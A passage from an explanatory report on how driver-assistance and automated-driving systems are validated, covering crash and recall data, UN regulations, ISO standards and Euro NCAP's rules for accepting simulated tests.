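They can, however, help engineers choose what to simulate. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) compares the share of cars with emergency braking in different kinds of crash. Emergency braking prevents many front-to-rear crashes, so cars that have it should make up a low share of those that still crash. Where their share is higher than average, the feature may be preventing fewer crashes. In 495,253 front-to-rear crashes, the share was higher than average for older drivers, on curved roads and on wintry surfaces. Cars with pedestrian braking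 were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. These associations do not prove that the braking failed, but they are good reasons to add icy bends to a test plan.

### Why better results for partial automation can mislead

IIHS (2024) describes two studies of Level 2 systems, which it calls partial automation, in BMW and Nissan cars. In police records, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring. Lane centring therefore seemed to prevent additional crashes.

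Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tested this explanation by comparing fast roads with slow ones. The apparent benefit was the same on both, even though drivers are most likely to use partial automation on fast roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must have caused at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one cause, since Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them and the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark.

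Cicchino's method could also be useful for checking studies of other features, because if a feature seems to prevent crashes where it hardly works, the comparison is biased. Her result does not show that partial automation is dangerous. The cars were five to 11 years old, so newer systems may do better. IIHS's president, David Harkey, nevertheless called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

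Insurance claims raise the same difficulty. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that, among Mazda cars of model years 2015–2023, claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower for cars with emergency braking alone and 39% lower for those with the fullest set of features. But the fuller sets came on newer cars, which also had better versions of emergency braking. Many of the prevented claims were for bumps in car parks, which automatic braking in reverse avoids, so the 39% is weak evidence about serious crashes.

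One of the added features, a warning for tired or distracted drivers, brought no further reduction in the number of claims. It works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41–86 mph, so it may act too rarely to affect that number. A monitor that detects distraction perfectly in a laboratory can still make no measurable difference in use.

IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that cars whose front crash prevention gets better ratings in the institute's track tests also have larger falls in insurance claims. This suggests that the tests can distinguish better systems from worse ones, though better-rated cars may differ in other ways too.

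### Crashes, complaints and recalls

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered in the moments before impact, according to an account quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*.

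CNN (2026) reports that the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and using a phone, and that the driver-monitoring systems in both crashes did not detect glances away from the road. According to Shepardson at Reuters, drivers could use BlueCruise at excessive speeds and switch off emergency braking while using it. Ford noted that one driver was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, which include better driver monitoring.

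These crashes needed three failures at once. The car did not brake, the driver did not look, and the monitoring did not make the driver look. The failures are not independent, since drivers look away partly because the car usually drives without trouble. Engineers who test each part separately may therefore underestimate the risk by multiplying the three failure rates. A simulation with an attentive driver would have recorded two late but safe stops. Reproducing the crashes would require simulating a driver who looks away and a monitoring system that fails to detect it.

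Investigators can also lack the data to work out what happened. The safety issues listed in NTSB (2026) include the absence of federal data-recording requirements and manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes they must report to NHTSA. A low count of reported crashes is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

False activations usually come to light through complaints. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars and pickups in the United States because software in their front cameras could cause unexpected braking, according to NHTSA (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) cites 376 reports by late April, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, and four injuries.

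Whether replay could have found this fault depends on what share of false brakings drivers reported. If the cars had averaged 10,000 km each and drivers had reported every false braking, 376 reports would mean one per 11 million kilometres, and 300,000 km of recordings would almost certainly have missed it. If drivers had reported only one in 50, the rate would be about one per 224,000 km, and the same recordings would have had a 74% chance of containing at least one. The recordings would also have to come from the same camera. Complaint counts show that a problem exists, but estimates of its frequency based on them can be wrong by a large factor.

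Official investigations are slow. NHTSA (2026) lists 1,182 reports in an investigation of unexpected braking that it opened in February 2022 and closed in June 2026. In May 2023, NHTSA also began examining false braking in Daimler heavy trucks from model years 2017–2022, some of which had already been on the road for years. It later moved to a fuller engineering analysis after counting 347 incidents, 24 of which involved crashes or fires.

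Repairs also take time. GM began notifying owners in April 2024 of a recall for emergency braking that could activate unexpectedly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026), GM had repaired 86% of the 55,755 vehicles a year later and 93% after two years, which left about 3,800 unrepaired. Crash and complaint figures from that period therefore mix repaired and unrepaired vehicles, and analysts have to separate the two to tell whether the repair worked.

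## When regulators and rating programmes accept simulation

Before an authority accepts a simulated test as evidence, the carmaker has to show that the simulation is good enough for the claim it supports. Engineers call this credibility assessment. An annex to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes it in detail. The regulation covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments negotiate such vehicle rules.

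### The steps of a credibility assessment

Suppose a carmaker wants to use simulation to show that its lane-centring system keeps the car in lane on dry motorway bends at 80 to 130 km/h. It first states that claim, then assesses how much depends on it. The annex suggests rating the harm a wrong result could do and the simulation's influence on the final decision. A tool that only helps engineers choose track tests needs less scrutiny than one that replaces some of them.

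The engineers then define the conditions the simulation covers, such as the bend radii, speeds and kinds of lane marking, and list what the model leaves out. If the model leaves out crosswind, the claim cannot extend to windy bridges.

Next they check the simulator itself for coding mistakes and numerical errors, such as those caused by long time steps. They also vary the inputs slightly to find out which ones matter. If raising the steering delay from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds doubles the drift, while 5% more weight hardly changes it, they have to measure the delay carefully but can use an approximate weight.

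The central step is to compare the simulation with physical tests inside the bounds. A real car drives a selection of the bends, and engineers compare its position in the lane with the simulated one. They can also compare detection rates and the moment braking starts. The selected bends have to be varied enough to justify confidence in the simulated results for bends that nobody drove.

The carmaker also has to justify the tolerance it allows between simulated and measured results. A car 1.9 metres wide has 80 centimetres on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane. If simulated and measured positions differ by up to 10 centimetres, a simulated drift of 50 centimetres off centre is a convincing pass, but a drift of 75 centimetres is not, because the real car might cross the line. The annex therefore expects manufacturers to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty of their simulations.

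Finally, the carmaker documents all this in a "simulation handbook". The carmaker also stores every version of the tool that produced approval data, links each result to the version that produced it, and records the training of the people who validated and ran the tool. Models with random elements should allow an exact rerun, so that an assessor can reproduce a particular failure.

The annex counts open-loop tests as virtual tests, including replay of recorded drives and shadow-mode tests. A carmaker that submits replay results for approval therefore needs a credibility assessment and has to show, for example, that its replay station delivers the recorded data with the right timing.

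Any manufacturer that submits virtual tests under Regulation 171 must provide such an assessment, but most of the steps are recommendations, and the annex gives no numerical tolerances. An assessor audits the documents and may run tests or ask the manufacturer to repeat some. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessor questions the manufacturer's choices.

### The new standard for qualifying simulators

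Until October 2026 there was no international standard for judging a whole simulator. On 7 October the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which covers open-loop and closed-loop test environments for automated driving systems. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full standard. In its March 2026 draft, ISO gave model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing as examples and said that the scheme could extend to set-ups with real control units or vehicles.

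Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the scheme qualifies an environment at three levels: its performance, its development process and its use. The lane-centring example shows why good performance alone is not enough. The simulator might match every track run on dry bends, but if its developers change the tyre model without repeating the comparison, the old match no longer supports new results. Even if nobody changes the simulator, the match does not support results from wet bends, because the comparison covered only dry ones.

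The specification does not cover validating individual models, such as a radar or tyre model, or evaluating the driving system's own performance. Its formal scope is automated driving, though a carmaker could apply the same method to lane centring. The specification can support an application under the new UN regulation on automated driving, but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

A qualified tool can still give wrong results. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios, simulation and track tests agreed in 96% of all cases but in only 65% of those close to the limit. A single pass is good evidence if the scenario lies within the validated bounds, the margin is clearly larger than the tolerance, and neither the tool nor the driving software has changed in a way that affects the comparison. Even then, the pass applies only to the parts the simulation includes.

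### Rules for automated driving

The table compares the main rules and Euro NCAP's rating programme as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or programme | Status | What may be virtual | What must be physical | Reports from cars in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | Supporting evidence, if it matches physical tests | Track tests and a drive in traffic | Critical incidents |
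| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Awaiting final adoption | Part of the evidence | Track and real-world tests | Required |
| Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving systems | Adopted June 2026; countries apply it through their own laws | Part of the evidence | Track and real-world tests | Required |
| UN Regulation 171, combined steering and speed control | In force since September 2024 | Variations on physical tests, if the authority agrees | Track tests and a drive in traffic | Serious crashes, plus a yearly report |
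| UN Regulation 152, emergency braking in cars and vans | In force since January 2020 | The carmaker's own preparation | Prescribed track tests | Not part of the rule |
| US standard 127, emergency braking | Deadline September 2029; proposal to move it to 2031 | Evidence behind the carmaker's own certification | The government's check tests | Not part of the standard |
| Euro NCAP | Current protocols since January 2026 | Performance predictions and evidence for dangerous cases | Randomly chosen check tests | Some field data, but no crash reporting |

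UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic. They must show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with those of physical tests.

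In June 2026 the UNECE forum approved two rules with a much wider scope, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries certify cars in different ways. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other member countries recognize the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

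Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The notice that started its final adoption is dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as parts of validation, followed by monitoring after release. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

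This gives simulation more influence than a fixed list of track tests would, because the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence. It also makes the authority's work harder, because an assessor reading a safety case has to judge whether the simulated scenarios are the right ones and whether the simulator is accurate enough for them, whereas a track test with a fixed pass mark gives a clear answer. To help assessors, the drafting group has prepared a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November 2026 session. A draft, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, covers simulation credibility but adds no new obligations.

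### Rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 relies more on fixed physical tests. The carmaker declares, for example, the highest speed at which its system avoids a stationary car on a straight road. The authority then carries out or witnesses track tests of the declared abilities and a drive in ordinary traffic. Simulation can cover variations on these tests, such as other bend radii or target positions, if the authority agrees. This is reasonable because the physical tests show whether the simulation is accurate in a few cases, and the simulation then covers the cases between them.

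In the track tests, the authority runs each basic test twice and, if one run fails, repeats it once. Two successes are enough to pass. If a function fails a fraction p of its runs independently, it passes with probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). A function that fails one run in ten passes 97% of the time, but one that fails three in ten still passes 78% of the time. Two or three runs therefore cannot reliably detect an inconsistent system, so the carmaker must also document that the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The quality of the carmaker's larger set of results matters as much as that of the witnessed runs.

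The reporting rules partly make up for what approval tests miss. Manufacturers must notify the authority as soon as practical after learning of a crash that caused an injury needing medical help, or set off airbags or similar protection, if the system was on at the time or had been within the previous five seconds. Once a year they also report the number of such crashes, how often the system switched itself off, how often it had to respond to a driver who did not react, and the distance driven with it active. An authority can use these figures to calculate crashes per kilometre, which the American crash studies could not do directly. The minimum required figures do not include unnecessary braking that harms nobody, so a fault like the one behind Hyundai's recall could cause hundreds of complaints before it appears in them.

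These details come from the original 2024 version of the regulation. Two later series of amendments exist, and proposals from spring 2026, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would also revise parts of the simulation annex.

#### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 sets out track tests of emergency braking in which a car approaches a vehicle or a pedestrian target. These tests are repeatable and hard to dispute, but they cover few situations. Regulation 171 also uses emergency braking as a benchmark, since a car with lane centring and cruise control switched on must protect its occupants and others at least as well as the separate safety systems would.

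Under the American standard, FMVSS 127, no authority approves the car before sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the car complies and must take reasonable care in doing so. It can base that certification partly on simulation, but the government can buy the car and run the standard's track tests. A car that hits the target in those tests fails, even if simulation predicted that it would stop in time. The standard also includes two tests for false activation, in which the car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests are useful, but they cannot show how rarely a car brakes falsely in ordinary traffic.

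FMVSS 127 does not require in-service reporting. A separate government order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but emergency braking alone is Level 0. Investigators therefore learn about faults in emergency braking mainly from complaints and from manufacturers, who have a general duty to report safety defects.

#### China

China regulates lane centring combined with cruise control as "combined driver assistance". In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for these systems, which would apply to new vehicle types from 2027. The draft included track and road tests and requirements for monitoring the driver. Chinese regulators also moved that year to make carmakers report accidents involving such systems. China is preparing a separate national regulation for automated driving. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs,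 China's representative told a UNECE meeting that this regulation builds on the draft of Global Technical Regulation 26 and adds more detailed provisions.

### How Euro NCAP checks simulated results

Euro NCAP's safety ratings are voluntary, but its protocol for virtual tests sets the numerical tolerances that Regulation 171 does not specify. Since January 2026, carmakers have been able to submit simulations as part of the assessment. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a carmaker predicts before testing how its emergency braking and warnings will perform in each cell of a grid of speeds and impact positions. A cell is green if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise it is yellow, orange, brown or red, in order of increasing impact speed.

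The carmaker may base its predictions on simulation or state them without evidence. Euro NCAP then draws cells at random and has a laboratory test them on a track. It excludes cells that the carmaker predicted as red, so it tests only cases where the carmaker claims that the system will help, which is the right way to look for false confidence.

When a carmaker claims performance in all of the protocol's frontal scenarios, its car undergoes 129 such track tests. If a tenth of the carmaker's predictions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the laboratory is practically certain to find some of them. But in a single scenario with three standard-range checks, the chance of finding an error is only 27%. The programme can therefore expose a carmaker that exaggerates throughout, but it can miss a weakness confined to one kind of encounter.

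#### The comparison between simulation and track

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) describes how a simulator qualifies. The carmaker first compares simulated and physical tests in-house. After submitting its predictions, it provides simulated data for the cells Euro NCAP has drawn, and the laboratory drives those cells on the track. At least 75% of the comparisons in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria. Text in square brackets, including the tolerances below, still needs confirmation from more data.

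| Measure | Tolerance, car follows or approaches a target head-on | Tolerance, target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision when emergency braking starts | ±0.2 s | ±0.25 s |
| Time-to-collision when the warning sounds | ±0.2 s | ±0.5 s |
| Distance left after stopping | ±1.0 m | No limit |
| Impact speed | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m/s |
| Similarity of the acceleration curves, from 0 to 1 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

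The timing tolerance for crossing targets can hide an important error. If the simulated car brakes 0.25 seconds earlier than the real one at 50 km/h, it starts braking 3.5 metres further from the pedestrian. The comparison still counts as a success in cells where both cars stop well short. In a harder cell that nobody tests on the track, the simulated car might stop with 2 metres to spare, while a real car braking at 8 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

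The curve comparison is also lenient. Euro NCAP first shifts the simulated curve in time so that both cars start braking together, which removes any difference in delay. It then scores the match with an ISO method that rates anything up to 0.58 as poor, and a simulator can qualify with a score in that range. In the harder cells of the grid, which Euro NCAP calls the extended range, the curve score is the only criterion for the simulator, though the laboratory still tests two of those cells per scenario.

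If the comparison fails, the carmaker may be able to simulate again. This is sensible if the first attempt contained a simple mistake, such as the wrong vehicle weight. But a carmaker that knows the track results can also tune the model to match them in those cells, so the new simulation should be checked against track tests in newly drawn cells.

#### Perception and dangerous cases

Euro NCAP allows simulations to assume "perfect perception", meaning that the software receives every object as soon as it enters the range and field of view in which the real sensors could classify it. The simulation can therefore test when the car starts to brake and how well it stops, but not whether a camera misses a pedestrian in dark clothes. To cover such perception failures, Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to provide real-driving data showing the function working in rain, low sun or clutter. A laboratory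 can also check some of these conditions on request.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from Euro NCAP and its test laboratories varied simple encounters for four cars. Some cars that did well in the standard test reacted much worse when the team placed traffic cones beside the road, parked a car nearby or turned the target slightly. A simulator that assumes perfect perception would not have shown the effect of the cones unless its developers had already known that cones confuse the sensors. Changes in the target's speed, path or starting position worsened the results more often, and a simulator can reproduce these changes.

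Simulation replaces the track most fully in cases that are too dangerous or too fast for the test equipment, including all car-to-car head-on collisions and crossing traffic faster than 60 km/h. To get credit for these cases, a carmaker must provide simulated results or data from its own track for a random selection made by Euro NCAP. If it simulates them, it must also simulate the easier cases in the same scenario. The laboratory can then check the simulator where testing is safe, although agreement at 40 km/h is weaker evidence about results at 80 km/h.

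A system that brakes hard in every doubtful case could score well in such tests, so a carmaker whose system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h has to submit a file showing that false activations are rare in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this in situations where the car should not brake, but the protocol sets no maximum rate of false activations.

### What ISO 21448 requires of simulation and replay

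ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from a system's limitations, is voluntary and not a type-approval rule. It applies to emergency braking as well as to automated driving. A manufacturer that follows it has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones.

Engineers can choose among simulation, tests with real hardware, track tests and replay for known scenarios, but they have to show that the method suits the question. If they replay a recording, for instance, they have to show that it came from the kind of sensor the car will use.

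Unknown scenarios are harder to find in simulation, because even random combinations in a simulator cannot produce a kind of reflection that the radar model leaves out. A recording can contain such a reflection even if nobody has noticed it, so replaying many kilometres of driving helps find unknown scenarios, as do driving on new roads and monitoring cars after sale.

ISO 21448 leaves it to the manufacturer to set and defend a target for the remaining risk. The earlier calculation, which compares false braking with rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, is an example, not a limit that every car must meet. Readers can therefore learn little about a system's safety from a company's claim to follow the standard unless the company also gives its target, test distance and number of failures.

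### Whether authorities should accept more simulation

The strongest reason to accept more simulation is that some necessary tests cannot be done any other way. No laboratory will stage a head-on crash at motorway speed dozens of times to find the speed at which emergency braking stops helping. A rule that accepted only physical evidence would in practice leave such cases out, and carmakers would have less reason to improve how their systems perform in them.

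Frequent software updates are another reason. Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether further tests are necessary. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,200 driver-assistance test variations in the current programme, compared with about 600 before. Fremont and colleagues managed 25 runs in half a day on their track. At that rate, driving each variation once would take 24 working days, not counting set-up, and repeating that for every update is impractical. AB Dynamics sells track-test equipment, so it has an interest in concluding that physical testing is still necessary, but its figures show why carmakers want simulation too.

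Those who urge caution point to the carmaker's control over the evidence. The carmaker usually builds or buys the simulator, chooses the physical tests for comparison, proposes the tolerance and writes the handbook. The annex to Regulation 171 also recommends that assessors not substitute their own judgement for the manufacturer's on the competence of its staff. Even an honest team that has spent a year tuning a simulator to its own track will naturally choose comparisons in which the simulator does well.

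Outsiders can rarely check the result, because the handbook goes to the authority, not the public, and few published studies compare simulated and physical test results for the same car. One assessor's mistake also affects other countries, because they recognize the approval under the 1958 agreement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, accordingly describes the new automated-driving rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

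Authorities could accept more simulation while relying less on the carmaker if they adopted Euro NCAP's practice of random checks. The carmaker would submit its simulated results first, and the authority would choose which passes to repeat on a track, with extra tests close to the limit. Publishing how many simulated passes failed on the track would let other researchers judge the simulators without seeing the carmakers' software. This would cost little compared with testing everything physically, but the authority would need its own budget for track time and the right to reject a simulator after a poor result.
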